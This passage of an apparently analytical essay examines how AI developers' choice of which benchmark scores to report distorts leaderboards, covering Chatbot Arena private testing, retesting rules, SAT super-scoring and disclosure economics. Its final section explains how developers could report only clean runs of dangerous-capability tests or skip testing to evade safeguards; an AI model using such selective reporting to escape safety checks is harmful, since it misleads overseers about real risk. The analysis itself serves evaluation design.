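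If τ and σ are both 10 points, observed scores have a standard deviation of 14.1 points. The highest of 27 normal draws is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 27 variants will appear to be about 28 points better than the family average. Half of the variance comes from real differences between variants, so about 14 of those points are real and 14 are luck.

| Spread in true quality (τ) | Noise (σ) | Observed lead of the best of 27 | Real part | Luck |
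|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 44.7 | 35.7 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |

The share of the lead that is real depends only on how much the variants differ and how noisy the evaluation is. Testing more variants increases the lead but does not change that share.

On a fixed benchmark, variants of one model tend to fail the same tasks, so they partly share the noise in their scores. Noise that all the variants share cannot affect which of them scores highest. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how large a lead over a rival must be to count as statistical evidence when the developer picked its entry from hidden variants. In their main illustration, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones,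 depending on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. Only the developer can measure this correlation, because nobody else sees the losing variants.

Sometimes the best version's lead reflects no real improvement. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) analyses an entry scored on public and private data sets. The best of about 20 late corrections improved the public score by 0.00921 but worsened the private score by 0.00025. Public scores were somewhat informative overall, since 45 of 65 changes moved both scores in the same direction. But the late corrections were small, and choosing the best of them mostly selected noise.

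### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Users of the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes are turned into a score for each model. A 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, came mainly from researchers at Cohere, a company whose own models compete on the site. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 comparisons and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had 16 more on the separate leaderboard for image tasks, bringing its total to 43. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta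 eventually made one model public, which entered the ranking in second place.

These counts depend on the models' replies about their origin, which can be wrong. The researchers could not identify the makers of another 14 private models, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. But private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

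Developers saw their private results and could withdraw any variant they did not want to release. This is max-score reporting applied to variants.

#### The simulation and the live tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the advantage by simulating a developer choosing among up to 50 variants whose true scores vary around 1200. Its summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text and an appendix report about 50 points from 20. The two results cannot both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants cannot lower the expected maximum. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, since Arena's criticism of the simulation also refers to a 100-point gain.

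The researchers also ran two live tests. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then compared two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The confidence intervals were wide. If they are 95% intervals, each identical copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. One such pair is not enough to estimate the average advantage from submitting twice. Chance alone would produce the 38-point gap between the two larger variants only about 3% of the time, so they probably differed in quality. But the researchers describe these two scores as the highest and lowest they obtained,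 which makes the gap weaker evidence than a comparison fixed in advance.

### Arena's reply

Arena objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. (Its reply gives the lower score as 1054.) It also argued that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, choosing among 50 tests with 3,000 votes added about 11 points, and this advantage shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

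The first objection is correct about the statistics, since the copies were identical and only noise separated their scores. But it does not answer the criticism, because a developer that could discard the lower score would benefit from that noise.

Arena's objection to the simulation is stronger. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck, and that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that observed scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, noise would have a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, so about 94% of the simulated gain would come from real differences between variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls the whole gain a bias, although most of it would come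 from releasing a better model.

Their estimates of the effect of luck alone are much closer. An appendix to the paper gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, but it uses an approximation that is somewhat too high. The exact expected maximum is 14.3 points, compared with Arena's 11.

A boost of this size can be worth several places in the ranking, though Arena calls it minimal. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model won 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th place. That win rate implies a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place on average, so 11 points would be worth almost four places. Luck matters more when each variant gets fewer votes. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 25 points.

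### What fresh votes do not remove

Votes cast after a release are independent of the luck that helped a variant win the private comparison. In the example with 27 variants, a score based only on these votes would average 14 points above the family average instead of 28. A developer with an equally good family but only one variant would average zero points above it. The larger developer therefore keeps a 14-point advantage, worth nearly five places at the spacing above, however many people vote.

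Whether this is unfair depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a model benefits from the developer's search and has no reason to discount the score. Someone comparing laboratories' training methods could be misled. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates a weaker model family outranking a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer can test variants privately. With the numbers here, a developer whose variants average 10 points worse would still release a model about 4 points better than its rival's only variant. Users would be right to prefer that model, but they could not infer from its score that its developer usually builds better ones.

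The paper recommends publishing every private score permanently, which is all-score reporting, and limiting how many variants each developer can test, for example to three at a time. Publishing every score would show readers how many variants the developer had tried, but the developer would still have the better model. With a limit of three, the best variant's real lead would be 6 points instead of 14, but users would get a model that was on average 8 points worse.

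Arena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But opportunity is still unequal, because a developer that can afford to train only one version gains little from being allowed to test 27.

#### Better on Arena or better in general

The part of a variant's lead that isn't due to chance shows an advantage only in what the evaluation measures. A variant that wins on Arena may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters.

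Private testing also gives developers data from conversations, which can help them adapt their models to Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of prompts Cohere collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. The researchers then trained three versions of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. Against a fixed competitor, these versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement did not carry over to that test.

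Arena fairly objected that the experiment cannot show how much a model would gain with human voters, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts. The experiment still shows that a developer can improve a model on one type of prompt without improving it on others, and new votes on similar prompts would not reveal that the gain is limited to that type. Also, 7.3% of the prompts the researchers saw in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

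According to The Decoder, Arena considers it a benefit if pre-release testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That view is reasonable for a site that measures preferences, but this adaptation gives readers less reason to treat the score as a measure of general ability.

### Retesting after release

Arena's defence suggests a third reporting rule, *retesting*. A developer may test as many variants as it likes in private, but it must then commit to one. The published score is based only on attempts made after that commitment, not on the private tests used to choose the variant.

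Arena has moved partway towards this rule. In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* marked a score as "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label remained until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

Arena updated its policy on 30 April 2026, and this version was still in place that August. The policy still lets developers test several variants before a release. Arena gives each variant an anonymous label and normally collects at least 1,000 votes on it, although the developer can withdraw it earlier. Arena shares the results privately and removes the variant from the site. If the developer later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes. Arena now does this however many variants the developer tested, but the policy no longer specifies how many votes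 are enough.

Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score at the end. If a developer could abandon a disappointing retest and start another, it would be back to max-score reporting.

The policy does not specify whether the private votes still count after the preliminary label disappears. If they do, luck fades only gradually. Noise of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. If Arena pooled that many private votes with 2,000 fresh ones, the 14 points of luck in the example would shrink to about 5, and it would take 10,000 fresh votes to reduce them to 1.5. Leaving out the private votes would remove the luck immediately. Hays and colleagues argue that private testing gives developers no benefit from noise, on the condition that the private votes are left out.

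#### The three rules in the pass-or-fail model

The original model can show how retesting compares with the other rules. The following extension is not in the paper by Kannan and colleagues. It uses the running example's numbers, so each variant has a 40% chance of being strong and the test is 80% accurate. Each variant's strength is independent of the developer's other variants, and developers do not know which variants are strong. A well-resourced developer tests two variants once each and releases one that passed, or either of them if both failed. Other developers have one variant and test it once.

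Each variant has a 44% chance of passing, so at least one of the two passes 69% of the time. As before, a variant has a 73% chance of being strong if it passes and a 14% chance if it fails. A well-resourced developer therefore releases a strong model 54% of the time, compared with 40% for other developers.

| Developer and rule | Strong released models rejected | Weak released models accepted | Reader's payoff per developer |
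|---|---|---|---|
| One variant, any rule | 20% | 20% | 0.200 |
| Two variants, max-score or all-score | 8% | 41% | 0.312 |
| Two variants, retesting | 20% | 20% | 0.344 |

Max-score and all-score reporting lead to the same decisions if one version's fail is not evidence against the version that passed. Real versions share most of their training, so such a fail would usually be some evidence, though less than a fail by the released version itself.

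Retesting is more accurate than either rule in this example. It also gives equally good models the same chance of acceptance, whoever made them. Well-resourced developers still get a larger share of their models accepted, 53% compared with 44%, but only because more of their models are strong.

The rule also works for ordinary reruns. If a developer privately tests one model many times, only the official attempt counts, so the error rates are 20% for everyone, as in the first-score outcome. Readers don't need to know the private scores or how many there were. A developer with enough compute for only one attempt can make that the official one, so the rule requires no extra compute.

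#### New runs and new tasks

Data science competitions have used a similar rule for years. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), the competition site Kaggle shows each participant's best score on a public leaderboard during a contest. Afterward, it determines the winners from scores on a different test set that participants could not see.

The different test set is important because rerunning the same tasks removes only the luck of the first run. If a developer chooses a variant on SWE-bench Verified and then reruns it on the same 500 tasks, the new score still includes any advantage the variant has from happening to suit those tasks better than other software problems. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of changing the tasks by repeatedly splitting benchmarks in half, ranking models on one half and checking their scores on the other. Across benchmarks, the average error in the top-ranked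 model's score was 2.38 percentage points. Their statistical correction reduced it to 0.73 points without new tasks.

New tasks cost money to write, and the developer or the benchmark's operator must also pay for another run. Arena avoids most of this cost because its users supply both the questions and the votes.

#### Releasing several copies

Retesting does not help if a developer publicly releases several nearly identical models, because each gets fresh votes and the luckiest may rank highest. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. They simulated it by treating Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. Adding one identical copy moved some models up seven or more places, based on the higher-ranked of the two.

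They propose that each developer rank its own models for Arena. If a model then scored higher than one its developer had ranked above it, Arena would lower its score to match. The two identical Aya models, for example, scored 1052 and 1069. If Cohere had ranked the first copy higher, both would have received 1052. If it had ranked the second copy higher, the scores would not have changed. Cohere could not have known which copy would score higher, so submitting both would have given its top model no expected advantage over submitting one.

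The proof holds approximately, for large numbers of models and votes, and developers may still have reasons to rank their models dishonestly. For example, a developer whose open model could win the ranking of open models might put it above a better closed model, so that a bad score for the closed model could not count against the open one. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard, which removes this incentive. A developer that doesn't know which of its models is better could find out through private testing, provided Arena kept those votes out of the public ranking.

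### Different models for different benchmarks

A developer with several variants can also use a different one for each benchmark. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him telling the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", and *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) also reports his account.

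LeCun was a senior insider, but he was leaving Meta on bad terms and said he had hardly been involved with its language models since the first Llama. His account is therefore good evidence that people inside the company believed the results were misleading, but we cannot tell from it how much choosing among models raised each score.

A developer that publishes the best result on each test, whichever variant produced it, is super-scoring in the strict sense, with variants in place of sittings. Suppose variant A scores 70 on coding and 60 on conversation, while variant B scores 62 and 69. The developer reports 70 and 69, an average of 69.5. Users can have A, which averages 65, or B, which averages 65.5, but no available model performs as well as the published results suggest.

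The problem remains even if luck doesn't affect the scores. Retesting A on coding and B on conversation would confirm both scores, but readers would still be misled because the results appear to describe one model. Requiring every score to come from the version the developer releases would fix this. Reporting every score would also expose the practice if the developer had to identify the version behind each one and publish every version's results on every benchmark.

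Arena has since adopted such a requirement for its own ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* noted in 2025 that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use. In April of that year, after the confusion over Llama 4, Arena said it was changing its policies to ensure fair and reproducible evaluations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Under its 2026 policy, a developer that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the right version. Arena can enforce this only for its own scores, so a developer could still use another variant for the benchmarks it runs itself.

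## How should a reader combine all the scores?

When a developer publishes every score, the reader usually has to make a single decision from a list of numbers. Suppose a developer runs a benchmark five times and reports 59, 61, 58, 60 and 63, in that order. A customer will buy the model only if it scores at least 61. The table shows the result of five ways of combining the scores, and how accurate each would be if the developer had planned exactly five reruns.

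| Rule | Result for this record | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 59 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 60.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Best score minus a correction for five attempts | 61.3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Three-quarters of the best score plus one-quarter of the worst | 61.8 | +0.9 | 0.8 |
| Best score | 63 | +1.7 | 1.0 |

The last two columns assume normally distributed noise with a σ of 1.5 points, as in the earlier examples. The figures in those columns and the later figures for reruns are calculations from that assumption, not published results.

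The customer would buy the model under the last three rules but not under the first score or the mean. For planned reruns, the mean is the best choice because every score carries the same amount of information and independent errors tend to cancel. If the noise is normal, no other unbiased estimate is more precise. The first score is also unbiased, but it ignores four-fifths of the data.

The corrected best score subtracts the amount luck is expected to add to the best of five scores, which is 1.16σ, or about 1.7 points. The reader must know σ to make this correction. Estimating σ from the five recorded scores gives 1.9, which would raise the correction to 2.2 points and lower the result to 60.8, so the customer would turn the model down. A reader who used the same σ for every model would correct erratic models too little and steady ones too much.

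The mean is less fair than the first score when developers have different budgets. Suppose strong developers' models have a true average of 62, weak developers' models have one of 60, and the pass mark is 61. If each developer runs the benchmark once, 25% of the strong ones fail and 25% of the weak ones pass. Taking the mean of five runs reduces both rates to 7%. A strong developer that can afford only one run is therefore more likely to fail than an equally strong one that can afford five. A weak developer with a large budget can still choose to run the benchmark once and keep its 25% chance of passing.

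### When the developer decides when to stop

The mean is unbiased only if the scores do not influence the number of runs. Suppose a developer's model has a true average of 60, and the developer stops as soon as a run scores above 60. If it has enough compute for only two runs, it stops after the first run half the time, and those scores average 61.2. In the other half, the first score averages 58.8 and the second averages 60, so their mean averages 59.4. Across both cases, the reported mean averages 60.3, which is 0.3 points too high.

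Each run is still a genuine measurement, but a lucky first run ends the record, so later runs dilute only unlucky first runs. With a limit of five runs, the mean is 0.45 points too high on average. Records with one run are about 1.2 points too high and records with five are about 1.0 too low, but the short records are much more common. Pooling every run from a thousand such developers would give the long records more weight and remove the bias.

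Correcting the best score for the number of attempts doesn't remove the bias. The developer in this example stops after one run half the time, and the correction for one attempt is zero. On average, the corrected best score is 0.6 points too high, slightly worse than the mean, and the uncorrected best is 1.1 points too high. The first score is unbiased because the developer has not yet seen a result it could react to.

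Statisticians disagree about how much a stopping rule should matter to someone who can see the whole record. A Bayesian reader starts with a belief about how good models usually are and updates it with each score. With the 80% accurate test used earlier, the record fail–fail–pass has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for a strong model and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for a weak one. A weak model is therefore four times as likely to produce this record. The Bayesian reader can ignore the developer's plan because these probabilities are the same whether the developer planned three runs or planned to stop at the first pass.

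A Bayesian reader also trusts short records less. If models usually score around 60, with a spread of 1.5 points, a reader who sees a single score of 61.2 estimates only 60.6. This lower estimate counteracts the excess in records that stop early.

The Bayesian argument holds only if the developer decided to stop based on scores that the reader can also see. If the developer already knew from private tests that its model was weak, stopping after a lucky pass would be evidence of weakness. In Kannan and colleagues' model, developers know their own strength, so a reader can end up counting only the first score. A benchmark's operator can avoid this problem by fixing the number of runs for everyone, but the number would have to be one that small developers can afford.

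### When later attempts are better

Suppose the developer fixed a fault in its model before the fifth run, which scored 63. The first score, 59, then describes a model that nobody will use. The mean of 60.2 describes neither version, since it combines four runs of the old version with one of the new.

A reader who knows when the repair happened can make a better estimate. The four earlier runs average 59.5. If repairs typically move a model's true average by about 2 points, up or down, the best estimate for the repaired model is two-thirds of the new score of 63 plus one-third of the old average, or 61.8. The weights depend on how much a model usually changes between versions relative to the noise in a single run. A reader with no idea how much a repair could change the model would have to rely on the 63 alone.

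This tempts developers to describe an ordinary rerun as a new version whenever the score is good. Retesting after release avoids this problem because the developer has to choose a version before the official run. Students have no equivalent of a fixed version, since everyone expects them to learn between sittings. A college that counted only the first score would penalise a student who did badly at sixteen and then studied for a year.

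### How the rule changes the number of attempts

Economists studied the incentive to retake tests long before the current debate about AI evaluations. *Retaking the SAT* (Vigdor and Clotfelter, 2003) uses data on applicants to three selective universities and models retaking as a search problem. Each sitting draws a score from a range of possible scores, and applicants continue while the expected gain from another draw exceeds its cost. When a college counts only the highest score, another sitting can raise the score that counts but not lower it. The rule therefore disadvantages applicants who find testing expensive, place a low value on admission, or are pessimistic about their own ability. A summary of an earlier presentation, in NBER's *Higher Education*, adds that these applicants came disproportionately from low-income African-American families.

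Vigdor described the results for a general audience in The American Prospect's *College Try*. The typical applicant in the sample took the SAT two or three times, and only 15% stopped after one sitting. Among applicants with the same first score, those who retook it tended to have richer and better-educated parents. Fee waivers did not remove this difference, because a poorer student might also have to give up a day's wages to take the test.

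Pessimism could affect developers too. A small company that cannot afford private tests may not know how good its model is, and may give up because of one bad score.

Vigdor proposed that colleges count either the average of all scores or the most recent one, so that applicants would risk something by retaking the test. One rule would work better than the other. Suppose an applicant knows their true average, does not improve between sittings and can take a second test for free. The table shows how much the option of a second test raises the expected score that counts when σ is 1.5 points.

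| What the reader counts | Value of a second attempt, in points |
|---|---|
| Best score | 0.85 |
| Latest score | 0.60 |
| Three-quarters of the best score plus one-quarter of the worst | 0.54 |
| Best score minus a correction for two attempts | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.30 |
| First score | 0 |

Counting the latest score removes less than a third of the incentive to try again, because an applicant with a good first score can stop. Averaging removes about two-thirds. As real-world evidence, Vigdor noted that most law schools averaged applicants' LSAT scores and that people retook the LSAT much less often than the SAT. This fits the theory, but law school applicants differ from high-school students in many other ways.

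### When applicants can study between attempts

In Ling and colleagues' model, the scoring rule affects how much students learn as well as how often they take the test. Suppose a student gets a lucky 700 in mathematics and a 600 in reading. Under super-scoring, the student can keep the 700 and study only reading. If the college counts the best complete sitting, the student has to prepare for both again, because a worse mathematics score would lower the new total.

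Super-scoring therefore makes a bad first sitting matter less, so students study less for it. Ling and colleagues prove that total effort falls if each hour of study is as burdensome as the one before. Scores can still rise if they are noisy enough that the extra luck from choosing the best result in each subject outweighs the loss from studying less.

On the other hand, super-scoring can attract able students who would otherwise not take the test, because it lets them spread their study over two sittings. This is easier if each hour of study is more tiring than the last. Suppose the effort of preparing for a sitting is the square of the hours spent. Studying two subjects for ten hours each then takes 20² = 400 units of effort for a single sitting, but only 10² + 10² = 200 if the student prepares for one subject per sitting. Some students will find the test worthwhile at 200 units but not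 at 400. The college benefits overall only if it gains enough of these students to make up for the extra luck in everyone else's scores.

The proof that effort falls assumes a constant cost per hour, while the proof about participation requires that cost to rise. With rising costs, total effort can rise or fall. The participation proof also treats the fee for a second sitting as negligible, which is questionable when the students are short of money.

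#### Correcting the best score

Ling and colleagues also simulate three ways to correct super-scores. One is the mix of best and worst results mentioned earlier. Another subtracts the points a student would expect to gain by luck from that number of attempts. The third subtracts a different amount for each wealth group, chosen so that the college admits about the same share of qualified students from every group.

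The first two columns of figures come from the earlier simulation of 10,000 students, in which only 25 of the 500 most able come from the poorest fifth. The last column comes from another simulation, in which the wealth groups are the same size and ability does not depend on wealth. There, 116 of the 500 most able come from the poorest fifth, so a few cases affect that group's error rates less.

| Rule | Qualified students rejected, poorest fifth | Qualified students rejected, richest fifth | Poorest fifth, ability unrelated to wealth |
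|---|---|---|---|
| Best complete sitting | 76% | 8% | 60% |
| Super-scoring | 76% | 9% | 58% |
| Mix of best and worst | 64% | 6% | 51% |
| Correction for number of attempts | 52% | 10% | 44% |
| Group-specific correction | 16% | 15% | 17% |

The three corrections rank in the same order in both simulations, but the benefit of the best–worst mix is uncertain. When Ling and colleagues varied the amount of noise and how much students cared about future costs, the average rejection rate for the poorest fifth was 68% under super-scoring, 67% under the mix, 61% with the correction for attempts, and 25% with the group-specific correction. Only the group-specific correction made a large difference across all these settings.

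Correcting for attempts cannot do much about unequal preparation. In a version where studying cost every group the same and only the cost of a retake differed, this correction reduced the poorest fifth's rejection rate from 48% to 29%. The group-specific correction reduced it only slightly further, to 23%. This version is the closest to ordinary reruns of an AI model, which involve no learning between attempts and which some developers can afford more of than others.

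The figures for the attempt correction also leave out its likely effect on how many students retake the test. The simulation applies the correction to students who had decided whether to retake under ordinary super-scoring. If they had known about the deduction in advance, some would presumably have taken the test only once.

These results do not directly test the finding of Kannan and colleagues. The simulation compares two best-score rules with corrections to them, but it doesn't include a college that counts only the first score or one that averages the scores. The college in the simulation also applies a fixed formula, whereas in the original model it considers what kind of applicant would send each record.

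A group-specific correction for AI developers would set a lower pass mark for those with small budgets. A foundation that wanted to fund promising research groups might accept this, but a hospital choosing a diagnostic model probably would not, since a developer's small budget does not benefit patients. The lower mark would also give large companies a reason to enter their models through small subsidiaries. Even for universities, Ling and colleagues warn that treating groups differently may raise legal problems.

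### Which combination predicts best

Colleges can also judge a rule by how well it predicts students' later results. *How Should Colleges Treat Multiple Admissions Test Scores?* (Mattern, Radunzel and colleagues, 2018) compared several rules using first-year college grades. ACT (2020) describes super-scores in that study as at least as predictive as the average, the highest and the latest score. Mattern and Radunzel call them slightly more predictive, and note that *The Validity of Various Methods of Treating Multiple SAT Scores* (Boldt, Centra and Courtney, 1986) had found something similar for the SAT. ACT had previously been reluctant to endorse super-scoring because its researchers thought it would overstate students' ability, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education.

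Super-scores still underestimated the grades of students who took the test many times. The table shows how much actual grades differed from predictions for students with a score of 23 out of 36. A positive number means students did better than predicted.

| Score used for the prediction | Took the test once | Twice | Three times | Four times or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | −0.20 | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.26 |
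| Average | −0.23 | −0.01 | +0.19 | +0.32 |
| Highest | −0.18 | −0.01 | +0.13 | +0.23 |
| Super-score | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.10 | +0.19 |

If super-scores mainly reflected luck, students who took the test four times would have earned lower grades than predicted. Averaging is the best method for identical reruns, but it underestimated their grades the most.

If retaking the test reveals motivation, as Mattern and Radunzel suggest, super-scores may predict well because they increase with the number of attempts, which gives some credit for persistence. Students who took the test four or more times had an average super-score of 25.6, which is 1.7 points higher than their average latest score of 23.9. The two scores are the same for students who took it once, so super-scoring in effect gives the most persistent group a bonus.

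Learning between sittings probably contributes too, since an average includes scores from before the student improved. It can't be the whole explanation, because then the latest score should have been the best predictor. Family money may also contribute. Vigdor and Clotfelter found that students who retake the test come from richer families than others with the same first score, and those families may be able to pay for tutoring in college or spare the student a part-time job. Grades alone do not show which explanation is right.

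ACT also has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells the test and used this research to support new retesting options. Mattern and Radunzel caution that their results on score gaps between groups could change if students retook the test in different patterns. The predictions would probably change too. If every applicant sat the test five times because a consultant recommended it, the number of attempts would be a poor measure of motivation.

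The ACT results also conflict with the correction proposed by Ling and colleagues, which lowers the scores of students who made more attempts. Among students with the same super-score, those who had taken the test at least four times did 0.19 grade points better than predicted, and those who had taken it once did 0.15 worse. A college should add something for extra attempts if it wants to predict grades, but subtract something if it wants to avoid rewarding wealth. The simulation doesn't model motivation separately, and its richer students retake the test mainly because it costs them less, so it can't resolve this conflict.

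### Does persistence mean anything for a developer?

The motivation argument works for students because the student who makes the effort to retake a test also later earns the grades. When a developer reruns an evaluation, the developer makes the effort but the customer uses the model, and a fifth run does not make the model better at fixing software.

A rerun also requires little persistence. It may cost thousands of dollars, but after the first run an engineer can often start another with a single command. The number of reruns therefore mostly reflects the developer's budget and how much it values a higher score. Willingness to pay for expensive reruns can be evidence of strength, but this follows from Spence's argument about costs, not from motivation.

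The number of attempts may still provide some information about the company, because a developer that tests its model carefully may also fix faults quickly and support its customers well. Someone signing a five-year contract could reasonably care about this. But the record would look the same whether the developer ran the evaluation twenty times to get a high score or to measure the model precisely. The developer's stated reason for the runs would be more informative than the number, especially if it published a plan beforehand.

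Planned reruns also lack the other advantages that super-scores may have for students. The model learns nothing between attempts, so a later score should get no more weight than an earlier one, and the best score is just the luckiest. If the developer had planned the five runs that gave 59, 61, 58, 60 and 63, the best prediction for a sixth would be their average, 60.2. A customer who expected 63 would see a score that high in only about 4% of further runs.

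## What changes when the developer would rather score low?

So far we have assumed that developers want high scores. But some evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by solving laboratory problems in making a biological weapon. On these *dangerous-capability tests*, a developer hoping to release its model without costly safeguards wants a low score. If it can choose what to publish, it will publish its lowest score, so the highest score over all attempts becomes the cautious figure.

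Which run a developer reports can decide whether it has to add safeguards, even when scores differ only because of ordinary noise. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores 60% or more, and its model's true average is exactly 60%. The developer will avoid the requirement 97% of the time if it reports the lowest of five runs, but only 3% of the time if it reports the highest.

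The highest score is also a better guide to misuse. Someone trying to make a weapon can ask a model the same question fifty times and needs only one useful answer, provided they can tell which one it is.

### Looking for a capability that rarely appears

The calculations in this section are extensions, not published results. Suppose 30% of models are dangerous, and at first neither the developer nor the reader knows which ones. A dangerous model shows the capability in a fraction q of attempts, a harmless model never shows it, and attempts are independent. An attempt is *clean* if the capability does not appear.

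A dangerous model shows the capability at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table uses q = 0.05.

| Attempts | Dangerous models that show the capability | Chance of danger if every attempt is clean | Developer's risk of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 28.9% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 20.4% | 12.0% |
| 27 | 75% | 9.7% | 22.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 3.2% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.3% | 29.8% |

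One success proves that the model is dangerous, so the reader needs to know only whether any attempt succeeded and how many attempts the developer made. The number matters because a single failed attempt is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

A clean record is no evidence of safety if the developer can leave attempts out. A developer with a dangerous model needs only 28.4 attempts on average to get 27 clean ones, and can then discard the rest. Any developer could present such a record, so a reader should still put the chance of danger at 30%.

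A harmless model may also seem to succeed because of a lucky guess or a grading error. If this happens in 1% of attempts, about 40% of harmless models will have at least one apparent success in fifty attempts, and only half of the models with an apparent success will be dangerous. Reporting the highest score then penalises developers that test a lot. Experts can correct for much of this by reading the answers that seemed to succeed and rejecting those that would not work.

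### How a duty to report can discourage testing

Suppose a developer may release its model unless a test reveals a dangerous capability, and must report every attempt. The risk of a blocked release is 1.5% with one attempt and 27.7% with fifty. Since the developer can also release an untested model, it does best by not testing.

A reader who can refuse a model may face the same problem. If 8% of models are dangerous and the reader accepts any model with less than a 10% chance of being dangerous, the reader will accept an untested one. The developer again has no reason to test, although 27 attempts would expose three-quarters of the dangerous models.

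Economists found a similar effect in markets for ordinary products. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory, a result they describe as paradoxical. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *How to Sell Hard Information*, summarise the conditions. The seller does not know the product's quality at first, but can take a test that reveals it fully. The only equilibrium is to test and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, and not to test if it is mandatory.

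Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and buyers pay its expected value. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers who took silence to mean "untested" would pay a silent seller 50. The seller could then test in secret and announce only a good result, earning 75 on average. Buyers can anticipate this, so they treat silence as a sign of a bad result. The seller has to test and disclose because it cannot prove that it did not test.

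If disclosure is mandatory and the authorities can detect hidden tests, buyers can infer that a seller who reports no results has not tested. An untested product therefore sells for 50. A tested one sells for either 100 or nothing, which also averages 50, so even a tiny testing cost deters the seller from testing.

Accounts of the original model differ on whether testing has a cost. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes testing as free, while *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) cites the original paper as a case of costly testing. In the example here, under voluntary disclosure, buyers can't take silence to mean "untested" as long as a test costs less than 25.

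Matthews and Postlewaite also ask whether buyers should be informed at all. If sellers can learn the quality only after deciding how much to produce, and changes in income hardly affect demand, buyers and firms agree on the answer. Both prefer buyers to be uninformed if income and quality are complements, meaning that extra money is worth more to someone with a good product, and informed if the two are substitutes. This comparison covers only the people who make and buy the product. Most victims of a biological attack would be neither, so it doesn't support leaving a dangerous model untested.

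#### Would voluntary disclosure work better for AI?

Voluntary disclosure works in the original model because the test is conclusive and a good result raises the price. A dangerous-capability test is noisy, so a developer can repeat it and publish only the attempts that found no dangerous capability. A good result may also earn nothing for a developer that could have released the model without one. The paradox therefore may not justify regulators leaving disclosure of these tests to developers.

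Developers may also know more than the reader before they run a formal test. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers, because voluntary disclosure gives them too much reason to look for information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) showed that mandatory disclosure no longer leads to the ideal outcome when owners already know more than buyers. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has even more reason to avoid a test whose result it must report.

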